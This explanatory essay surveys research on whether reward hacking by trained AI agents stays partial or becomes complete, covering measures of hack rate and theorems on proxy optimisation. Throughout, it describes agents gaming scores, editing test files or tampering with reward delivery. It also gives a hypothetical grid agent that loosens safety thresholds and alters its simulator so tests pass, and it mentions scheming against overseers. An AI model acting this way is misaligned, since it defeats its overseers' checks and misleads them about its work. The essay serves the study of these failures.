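# Is reward exploitation partial or complete in trained AI agents?

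## What partial and complete exploitation mean

Reward exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking, happens when an AI agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It arises because designers can rarely score exactly what they want, so they score a substitute. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code. Most researchers accept that exploitation happens but disagree about how far it goes. An agent that has found one flaw in its scoring might exploit it everywhere, whatever the consequences, or it might cheat in a few places and do most of the work properly. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it comes from people using "partial" to mean different things.

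An agent is a system that takes actions, and its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with higher reward more likely. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward, the score that would measure what the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with a robot in a house of three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore earns 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Suppose the robot has time for only one of these two options and at first picks the attic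 one time in ten. Its average proxy reward is then 0.1 and its average true reward is 1.9. If training makes it pick the attic half the time, the averages become 0.5 and 1.5, and if it always picks the attic, both are 1. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the natural logarithm of each choice's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the choices the trained policy makes. Here it is 0 at the start, 0.51 when the robot picks the attic half the time, and 2.3 when it always does.

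In symbols, the KL divergence of a trained policy π from a starting policy π₀ is the sum over actions *a* of π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)]. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that many methods for training language models subtract β times this divergence from the proxy reward, which penalises the policy for moving away from π₀. With β = 1, the robot's best policy under the penalised score cleans the attic 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.96% of the time, though the house and the flaw in the proxy are the same. A hack rate well below 100% may therefore reflect the training set-up more than the agent.

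### Gaming the score and tampering with it

Specification gaming means exploiting flaws in what the reward measures while leaving the reward process intact. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the best-known case, in which an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

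Reward tampering means interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a hypothetical capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

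The boat still has to hit targets, which the designers chose to measure, whereas an agent that writes its own score need not play at all. The remedies also differ. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward model (a network that learns to predict human judgements of quality) can in principle fix gaming. Tampering bypasses the reward model, so designers would have to protect the software, hardware and feedback it relies on.

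The line between gaming and tampering is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could forbid tampering if its inputs included the effects of tampering. Papers also use the terms differently. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls manipulation of the measurement itself wireheading. If a coding agent's reward is the verdict of a test suite, writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers usually counts as gaming, while editing the test file counts as tampering. A study that groups both as "cheating" cannot show whether an agent has moved from one to the other.

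### Five questions inside one

Asking whether exploitation is graded or all-or-nothing mixes five questions, and one agent can give a different answer to each.

| Question | Measure | Graded answer | All-or-nothing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | Hack rate: the share of attempts that exploit the reward | The rate settles between 0 and 100% | The rate goes to nearly 100% |
| How costly? | Severity: true reward lost, or harm done, when exploitation occurs | Most of the task still gets done | The agent abandons the task or does serious damage |
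| How widely? | Breadth: the range of tasks and situations with exploits | A few tasks | Every task that offers a loophole |
| How far up? | The share of exploits that interfere with the reward process | Gaming only | Gaming leads on to tampering |
| How suddenly? | Onset, and the steepness of the curve after it | A slow climb | A jump within a few training steps |

The hack rate depends heavily on the counting rule. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carries out the action and its purpose is clear from the commands themselves. Attempts that the agent later reverts, or that the system blocks, still count. *Incident-Arena* (2026) gives each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and reports three hack rates from the same transcripts: attempts (0.3 or higher), exploits (0.85 or higher), and successful exploits, which also earn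 the reward. For long runs, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) separates the overall rate from the conditional rate, the chance that an agent exploits again after its first exploit. When the conditional rate is much higher, the overall rate probably combines runs in which the agent has not yet found the exploit with runs in which it found the exploit and kept using it.

Measuring severity requires measuring true reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, train agents on a proxy, then score the trained policies on the true reward and measure the drop. This works in a simulator, where the experimenter defines both rewards. Open-ended writing has no available true score, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a substitute. One language model judges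 quality, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contains a planted feature such as self-praise. They track the gap between the total score and the quality score. Because the bonus is always 0 or 0.5, the average gap is half the share of answers with the feature, so it measures how often the hack occurs rather than how severe it is. Severity can be measured only from the quality score, which could fall, stall or keep rising while the gap widens.

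*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* starts with the intuitive idea of a policy that performs poorly under the true reward, and notes that this is hard to formalize. Whether a policy performs "poorly" depends on the baseline. An agent whose true reward rises from 1 to 3 has improved on its starting policy, but it has done worse than it could have if honest training would have raised that reward to 5.

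To measure breadth, researchers need results for each task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports them in a grid of eight models by twenty tasks, which makes it easy to see which tasks were exploited. Each cell lists the exploits found in three runs, or a dash if there were none. A dash is only weak evidence that a model doesn't exploit the task, because an agent that exploits it one time in five will show no exploits in three runs about half the time. Breadth also raises the question of whether a habit the agent learned on one problem carries over to another. The test bed in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit for making such comparisons.

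To test whether gaming leads to tampering, researchers have to label each exploit by what it acts on. Wang, Tian and colleagues define four levels. At the lowest level, the policy inflates surface features such as length or flattery. At the second, it takes shortcuts that reach an acceptable answer without the intended work. At the third, it manipulates the judge, and at the highest, it interferes with tests, logs or tools. Researchers can then train an agent on the lower levels, give it the opportunity to tamper, and compare it with an agent that never learned to game, since they can't tell whether the gaming made any difference without that comparison.

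Judging whether exploitation appears suddenly requires measuring it over time. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define onset as the first training step t at which the hack rate, H_t, reaches a threshold of one half. Reporting onset as a single step can make a slow change look abrupt. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore compute onset under twelve pairs of thresholds and report the whole interval. A narrow interval means that the choice of threshold hardly matters. Pan and colleagues mainly compare models of different sizes, looking for phase transitions, which are sharp drops in true reward that come with a change in behaviour. An exploit could appear abruptly as models grow and still spread slowly within any one training run.

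### An agent that exploits 40% of the time

Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks 100 times. It exploits the reward on every attempt at four of the tasks and never on the other six. Its overall hack rate is 40% (400 of 1,000 attempts), so exploitation is partial on average, even though it is either complete or absent on each task.

Now suppose a second agent exploits the reward in 40% of its attempts on each of the ten tasks. Its hack rate is the same as the first agent's, but its breadth is 100% instead of 40%. To repair the first agent, its designers can look for flaws in four verifiers, the automatic checks whose verdicts serve as reward. The second agent's designers have to address exploitation on every task. Selection also affects the two agents differently. Suppose a company runs each agent ten times per task and keeps the attempt with the highest proxy reward, and that exploits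 outscore honest work. The first agent still delivers exploits on four tasks in ten, while the second delivers one 99.4% of the time, because ten attempts will almost never all be honest. Real averages can hide the same kind of variation between tasks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the pooled rate is 57.1%, but the rates for task families range from 16.3% to 82.5%.

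The first agent might also be a snapshot taken partway through a change. If each of its ten tasks flips from honest to exploited in a single step, one at step 100, the next at step 200, and so on, the average hack rate climbs by ten points every hundred steps. With more tasks, the average would look like a smooth ramp, even though each task changes suddenly. At step 400 the hack rate is 40%, and we can't tell from that number whether the agent will stay there or reach 100% at step 1,000.

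Rare disasters are also hard to see in averages. Suppose one agent exploits its reward in 40% of attempts and loses 1 unit of true reward each time, while another does so in one attempt in a thousand and loses 400 units. Both lose 0.4 units per attempt on average. The second looks 400 times safer by hack rate, but it is the one that might delete a customer's data. A test of 200 attempts has an 82% chance of missing the second agent's exploits entirely, and a tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

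### The two positions

One position holds that exploitation takes over under enough optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how hard training maximises the proxy, and it can come from more steps, larger models, more samples or a looser KL limit. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so an exploit that earns more than doing the task as intended becomes more common, which gives training more exploits to reinforce. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, says that an agent that finds an easy way to high reward "won't be inclined to stop". Wang, Tian and colleagues add that exploitation moves up their ladder as pressure grows. They rely on Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law also has formal versions.

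*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a different argument for why an agent might tamper with its reward. Its idealised agent must infer its goal from the rewards it receives. A large reward might mean that the world is now in a state people like, or that the goal is simply for the reward to be sent. No observation can refute the second reading, and an agent that takes it seriously has a reason to seize control of how the reward arrives.

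The other position is that exploitation stays local and bounded. People who hold it can accept the feedback argument wherever an exploit earns reward, the agent can find it, and doing the task as intended earns less. They doubt that these conditions hold everywhere at once, because loopholes differ from task to task and designers close some of them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives examples of agents that learned from a reward model without gaming it, though it leaves open whether this will hold up in practice. Everitt and colleagues describe agent designs under which tampering is no longer a way to get more reward, however capable the agent becomes. Agents may also abandon some exploits without intervention. Dharna and colleagues discuss a Minecraft agent that could collect the reward for a crafting table without making one. Without a real table, the agent can't build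 further tools, so over a whole game the exploit loses more reward than it gains. They suggest that an agent that has learned to craft properly will stop using it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the divergence of proxy from target as something to measure, and does not presume that stronger optimisation must produce it.

Some researchers hold a version that is only about severity. The LessWrong post *reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* describes their view that reward hacking has little to do with severe misalignment and that attention should go instead to scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue its own goals. A commenter replies that any reward hacking that requires deception already counts as scheming.

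Someone who expects complete exploitation can blame any partial result on too little pressure, and someone who expects partial exploitation can blame any complete result on a loophole that was too wide and artificial. A fair test would therefore set four conditions beforehand: the loophole stays open, the agent has found it, exploiting it earns more reward than honest work, and training continues well after exploitation begins. If exploitation is complete, the hack rate on each such task should then approach 100%, exploits should appear on tasks outside the training set, true reward should fall as the proxy rises, and tampering should become more common than in a comparison agent that never learned to exploit rewards. If exploitation is partial, the hack rate on individual tasks should level off below 100% and stay there under further training. The agent should remain mostly honest on other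 tasks that have loopholes, true reward should keep most of its gains, and tampering should be no more common than in the comparison agent.

Several kinds of results can't settle whether exploitation is partial or complete, though they may seem to. A low hack rate in an agent that never encountered the loophole reflects how the agent explored. A plateau that a KL penalty holds in place, like the robot's 23%, is consistent with both positions. When experimenters put the same loophole in every task, a 100% hack rate shows how often the agent will use that loophole, but not whether it would look for another.

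## Theorems about unlimited optimisation of a wrong objective

Several theorems formalise the idea that pursuing a slightly wrong objective hard enough destroys nearly everything of value. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that unless the future inherits human values in detail, it will contain "almost nothing of worth". For example, a mind with almost every human value except our dislike of repetition might replay a single optimised experience until the end of time. Yudkowsky adds that there is more than one value whose omission would be this destructive, though this isn't true of every value.

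However, some wrong objectives do little harm. The online post *On the fragility of values* considers an agent that maximises the sum of the right values, U, and some wrong ones, W. If W can only range from 0 to 1, the agent will never give up more than one unit of U, because it can gain at most one unit of W in return. If one unit of U matters little, the resulting world is still good. Maximising a wrong objective therefore leads to disaster only if the objective is wrong in particular ways, and the theorems are attempts to identify those ways.

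### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models an incomplete objective. A state s of the world consists of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises. The designers can't list every attribute, so the robot's proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L. The attributes compete for the same resources because a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower limit. The robot keeps changing the state within these constraints until the proxy is as high as possible.

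If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower limit. If the robot stopped while a missing attribute was still above its lower limit, it could reduce that attribute slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on an attribute the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the robot had not yet reached the maximum.

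Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, since the best feasible state might also have those attributes at their limits. Their main theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss, which is roughly that moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. Formally, for every number u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. This condition holds exactly when, for any proxy with missing attributes and any level u, the robot eventually pushes true utility to u or lower, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

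*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates these assumptions with an example in which true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness, x. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the resource budget as the one before. The best feasible state is x = y = 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64. Suppose the world starts at x = y = 3, with a true utility of 6. If the robot first uses the spare resources to increase happiness, true utility rises to 6.58. It then falls as the robot trades beauty for happiness, and ends at 4.25 with no beauty left.

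The table shows what happens if beauty can fall further, and if costs are instead constant, with the constraint x + y ≤ 6.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness, doubling costs | True utility, doubling costs | Final happiness, constant costs | True utility, constant costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 6 | 6 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | 16 | 6 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | 106 | 6 |

If each additional unit of an attribute takes twice the resources of the last, lowering beauty from 0 to −100 raises happiness by only 0.07 units. The robot still makes this trade because the proxy doesn't include beauty. If every unit takes the same resources, each unit of beauty given up adds one unit of happiness, so true utility stays at 6 however far the robot goes. Unlimited loss in this example therefore requires both diminishing returns and an attribute that can keep falling.

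Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy. These formulas imply that revenue and engagement quality end at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, which gives a true utility of 14.1, compared with a best possible 20. Negative values also use up resources, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would not raise the proxy, and the loss stops at 29%.

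Neth has two criticisms of the main theorem. First, the lower limits may prevent the harm. If the world starts at x = y = 2, with a true utility of 4, maximising happiness raises true utility to 4.25. Second, the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a floor, though proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which it hits that minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave the world worse off than it started. In the happiness example, Actual Balance holds at x = y = 3 but not at x = y = 2. This condition is more believable, but it guarantees less, since the loss could be small. Neth also stresses that these are long-run results, which don't show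 how soon the harm would occur.

Both versions assume that the designers never change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating it can lead the robot to the best feasible state. At each update, the proxy must cover the attributes that currently give the most and the least true utility per unit of resources, and the robot must leave all the others unchanged. Neth replies that this requires designers to measure every attribute, and that designers use proxies largely because they can't.

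### Almost every proxy is hackable

A proxy can be wrong in ways other than leaving out an attribute. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ can raise the average proxy reward, J₁, but lower the average true reward, J₂, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the average proxy reward never lowers the average true reward.

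In another version of the paper's cleaning robot example, the owner values each of the three rooms at 1, and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot can only pick a fixed set of rooms to clean, but hackable if it can also choose at random. One policy is to clean the attic and the kitchen half the time and otherwise do nothing, which earns an average proxy reward of 0.5 and an average true reward of 1. Another is to clean only the attic 60% of the time and otherwise do nothing, which earns an average of 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

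Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the robot can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same score and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Suppose the two rewards agree on which policy is best and which is worst. For any other policy, some mixture of the best and worst policies has the same true reward, and some mixture has the same proxy reward. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy is unhackable, the same mixture must therefore match both rewards for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

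The theorem still applies even if we consider only policies that are already close to optimal. Useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, but training a neural network adjusts probabilities almost continuously instead of choosing from a short list of policies.

Hackability means that exploitation is possible, but it doesn't measure the loss. Suppose the proxy rewards all three rooms but values the kitchen at 1.001 instead of 1. This proxy is hackable because cleaning only the kitchen, 99.95% of the time, earns more proxy reward and less true reward than always cleaning only the attic. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is what the owner wants. The definition also counts policies that the agent would be unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and remark that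 a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, which would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward.

### One wrong state is enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how bad the final result can be if researchers train an agent until its value function, g, is close to the human one, f, and then release it to optimise the world. They define an optimiser as a rule that takes g, a starting probability for each state of the world and a level of power, k, and returns new probabilities. The rule must leave the probabilities unchanged at k = 0 and never lower the expected value of g as k rises. As k grows without limit, the probability must concentrate on states where g is close to its maximum, and the expected value of g must approach that maximum. One such rule multiplies each state's probability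 by e^(kg) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

A value function g is called η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and all starting probabilities, expected human value ends at η or below as k grows without limit. If it ends at the lowest human value of any state, g is called catastrophic.

In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, N, and the human value function f and the AI's value function g both range from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that g and f differ on at most a share β of the states. Suppose humans don't rate all states equally and rate none of them 1. A catastrophic g can then satisfy the guarantee exactly when β ≥ 1/N, which means the guarantee allows at least one wrong state. Such a g assigns 1 to the state that humans rate lowest and matches f everywhere else. A powerful enough optimiser of g will end up in that state, because g rates it highest.

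Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Turning slows the trains, and they crash if both turn.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with humans on three of the four states and still crashes the trains. With 20 switches there would be 2²⁰ states, slightly more than a million, so a catastrophic agent could pass a test that required agreement on 99.9999% of them.

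The test can be looser if humans rate some states as perfect. If going straight were worth 1, a catastrophic value function would have to mark that state down and the crash up, so it would differ from the human one on two states out of four. In general, if humans use at least three different ratings, β must reach (M + 1)/N before a catastrophic value function can pass, where M is the number of perfect states. In a continuous world, perfect states don't help, because a value function with a thin enough spike at the worst state can pass the test, however strict it is.

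A high rate of agreement is a poor safeguard because a single large error can mislead a maximiser, so the size of the errors matters more. A theorem in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) implies that the loss from maximising a proxy is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option, plus the largest amount by which it overrates any option. In the railway example, the agent rates the best state correctly but overrates the crash by 1, so the bound is 1, and the actual loss is 0.9. If g were never off by more than 0.1, the loss could not exceed 0.2, but that limit on the error would have to hold in every state the agent could reach, including untested ones.

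### Proxies that include everything

Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider too narrow a class of proxies. A proxy might include all the attributes but weight them wrongly, or it might measure something correlated with true utility. Neth still thinks proxies with missing attributes are worth studying, because some things are hard to measure.

Cross and colleagues respond by studying proxies that rise with every attribute humans value but trade the attributes off at different rates. Maximising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that, when the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction.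 Under some value functions of this kind, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

This reply shows that a proxy that includes every attribute can still cause serious loss, but the loss is much more limited than when an attribute is missing. In the happiness and beauty example with doubling costs and a lower limit of 0, the worst points on the frontier are its two ends, where true utility is 4.25, or 64% of the best possible. No proxy that rises with both attributes can do worse. A weighted sum reaches the end with no beauty only if it weights happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty. If the ratio is two to one, true utility settles at 6.47, a loss of less than 3%. If beauty could fall to −10, the weighted sum would need a ratio of about 20,000 to one to push beauty that low. A proxy of this kind could be fully catastrophic only if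 the worst state in the feasible region lay on the frontier, and Cross and colleagues consider such regions unnatural.

### From possible to likely

None of these results gives the probability that training will produce a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. To calculate the probability, researchers would need to know which value functions training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler functions are more likely, but the result would then depend heavily on how one measures simplicity.

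Suppose training misjudges one of the four railway states, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if the misjudged state is the crash (one chance in four) and its value exceeds 0.9 (one in ten), so this happens 2.5% of the time. Now suppose there are 20 switches, humans still rate the best state at 0.9, and training gives random values to 1% of the states. That is more than 10,000 states, and at least one of them is practically certain to exceed 0.9, so the agent will almost certainly choose a state it has misjudged. But because its errors are unrelated to human values, it is effectively choosing a state at random and will rarely choose the very worst one.

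How bad that would be depends on what a random state is like. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider worlds where most outcomes are worth almost nothing. An untrained robot in such a world falls over and does no harm, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange everything. They also imagine a highly capable coding agent that manages an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could fix this flaw once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

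Marklund and colleagues then calculate how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain for maximising it to be safe, meaning that average true reward reaches a threshold, V. The minimum, in bits, is D/p. p is an upper limit on how likely a capable agent is to bring about any particular outcome it aims for, averaged over possible environments. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability q, where q is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary goal. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, D is 2.33 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive, but they have far more extreme numbers in mind. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent, including all its future inputs and logs, might take terabytes,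 and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The calculation also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. This is a strong assumption, because designers train reward models hoping they will generalise to new cases. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it by allowing groups of similar outcomes to share a reward. They argue that the minimum stays large if an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group usually can't reach the others.

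Except for the hackability result, these theorems describe agents that maximise a fixed objective without limit. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen, so it no longer explicitly optimises any objective. It might still behave as if it were pursuing one, and they do not settle when such a system would be safe.

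## Theorems about limited optimisation

Real training stops before it maximises the proxy reward, so the effects of partial optimisation matter. Goodhart's law suggests that true reward first rises with the proxy, then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically and measures how often it occurs.

### Why a small change in reward can flip a policy

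Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). This is how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less because the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The policy's return, or average total discounted reward, is the sum over all state-action pairs of η(s, a) times the reward for that pair. Return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure.

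With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, such as a triangle or a cube. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. A linear function on a polytope has its maximum at a single corner unless several corners tie. An agent that fully maximises its proxy therefore either always exploits in a given state or never does, unless an exploit and honest work tie exactly. It could still exploit in some states and not in others, because a corner fixes the action for each state separately.

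For example, suppose a robot makes a single decision. Cleaning properly has a true reward of 1, hiding the dirt has 0.6 and doing nothing has 0, but the proxy scores them 1, 1.1 and 0. With only one decision, the occupancy measure is just the three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle. The robot starts by choosing at random, which gives an average true reward of 0.53. If it changes its probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, the probability of doing nothing falls to 0 first. At that point the robot is on an edge of the triangle, cleaning properly 48% of the time and hiding the dirt 52% of the time, and its true reward is 0.79. It can then raise the proxy further only by hiding the dirt more often, which lowers its true reward to 0.6 by the time it always hides the dirt.

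Now suppose the proxy reward for hiding the dirt is 0.9 instead of 1.1. The robot reaches almost the same point on the edge, with a true reward of 0.81, but then moves the other way and ends up always cleaning properly. This change makes little difference until the robot reaches the edge, where it determines which corner the robot goes to.

The same thing happens in larger problems. Karwowski and colleagues treat each reward function as a vector and measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward, ignoring differences that can't affect how the rewards rank policies. If the angle is less than 90° and the policy starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of steepest ascent on the proxy raises true reward. The path turns each time it reaches a new face, and true reward may then start to fall. The proxy also rises less per unit of distance after each turn, which makes a fall more likely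 as optimisation continues. Real training algorithms follow this path only roughly.

To find out how common these falls are, Karwowski and colleagues simulated small worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each world they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy at a range of pressures. True reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. This figure counts any fall, however small, so it measures how often over-optimisation occurs but not how much true reward is lost. It also depends on how they generated the proxies, and human designers don't choose proxies at random.

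They propose stopping training early. Suppose designers know that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at most φ + θ from the true reward, so it can't lower true reward unless that sum exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop when φ exceeds 90° − θ. In the cleaning example, θ is 28° and a step along the edge is at 85° to the proxy, so the robot stops at the edge and keeps its true reward of 0.79. With the other proxy, θ is 18° and the step is again at 85°, so the robot also stops at the edge and misses the rise in true reward from 0.81 to 1.

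In the simulations, this rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It lost less when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule also requires a correct upper limit on θ. If the true reward is further from the proxy than designers believe, the result can be as bad as if they had never stopped early.

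### How a KL penalty sets the hack rate

A KL penalty of strength β also limits optimisation pressure. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, gives the formula for the best policy under this penalty. Each output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the output's proxy reward.

Suppose the starting policy exploits one time in a thousand, all honest outputs earn the same reward, and the exploit earns 1 more.

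| β | Multiplier, exp(1/β) | Hack rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.9998% | 6.9 |

The hack rate changes continuously and never reaches 100%, but the change is steep. It climbs from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.21 to 0.11, so a researcher who tried only 0.5 and 0.1 would see what looks like a jump. When the exploit is rarer in the starting policy, the climb happens at lower β and more abruptly. If the starting policy exploits one time in a million, the hack rate climbs from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062.

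The hack rate depends on the exploit's reward advantage divided by β, so it can vary widely between tasks in the same training run. At β = 0.1, the hack rate reaches 13% for an exploit with an advantage of 0.5 and 96% for one with an advantage of 1. If honest work earns more reward than the exploit, more optimisation pressure makes the exploit rarer.

Cross and colleagues use the same formula for one of their optimisers, with power k = 1/β. An agent that would be disastrous at full power can still be useful at moderate power. Their railway agent, for example, crashes the trains in the limit. But if it starts with a 0.1% chance of a crash and is equally likely to choose each of the other three states, average human value rises from 0.67 to 0.88 at k = 20, then falls to 0.41 at k = 60 and 0.01 at k = 100.

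A proxy can also score a worse output higher when most of its weight is on true acceptability. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the proxy as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an output and s is a spurious feature. With α = 0.7, an output with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.63, while a worse one with q = 0.5 and s = 1 scores 0.65. Lowering β then favours the worse output.

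When the starting policy rarely gives a good answer, the KL penalty discourages that answer as much as an equally rare exploit. He and colleagues therefore apply it only to outputs that the proxy rates much more highly than other reward models do. In their image experiments, penalising about 10% of the outputs was enough to prevent reward hacking.

Another way to apply optimisation pressure is best-of-n, which samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If an exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each output and outscores everything else, best-of-n selects it about 1% of the time with n = 10, 10% with n = 100 and 63% with n = 1,000. Its probability can never exceed n times the starting value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise and then a fall in true reward "an inevitable property" of a broad class of selection methods that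 includes best-of-n. This can't hold for every proxy, because a proxy that ranked outputs exactly as the true reward does would never cause a fall.

### When rare errors are enormous

The exploits so far had a fixed reward advantage, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that can be arbitrarily large. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. The result depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Human height has a light tail because nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail because a few people are thousands of times richer than average. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

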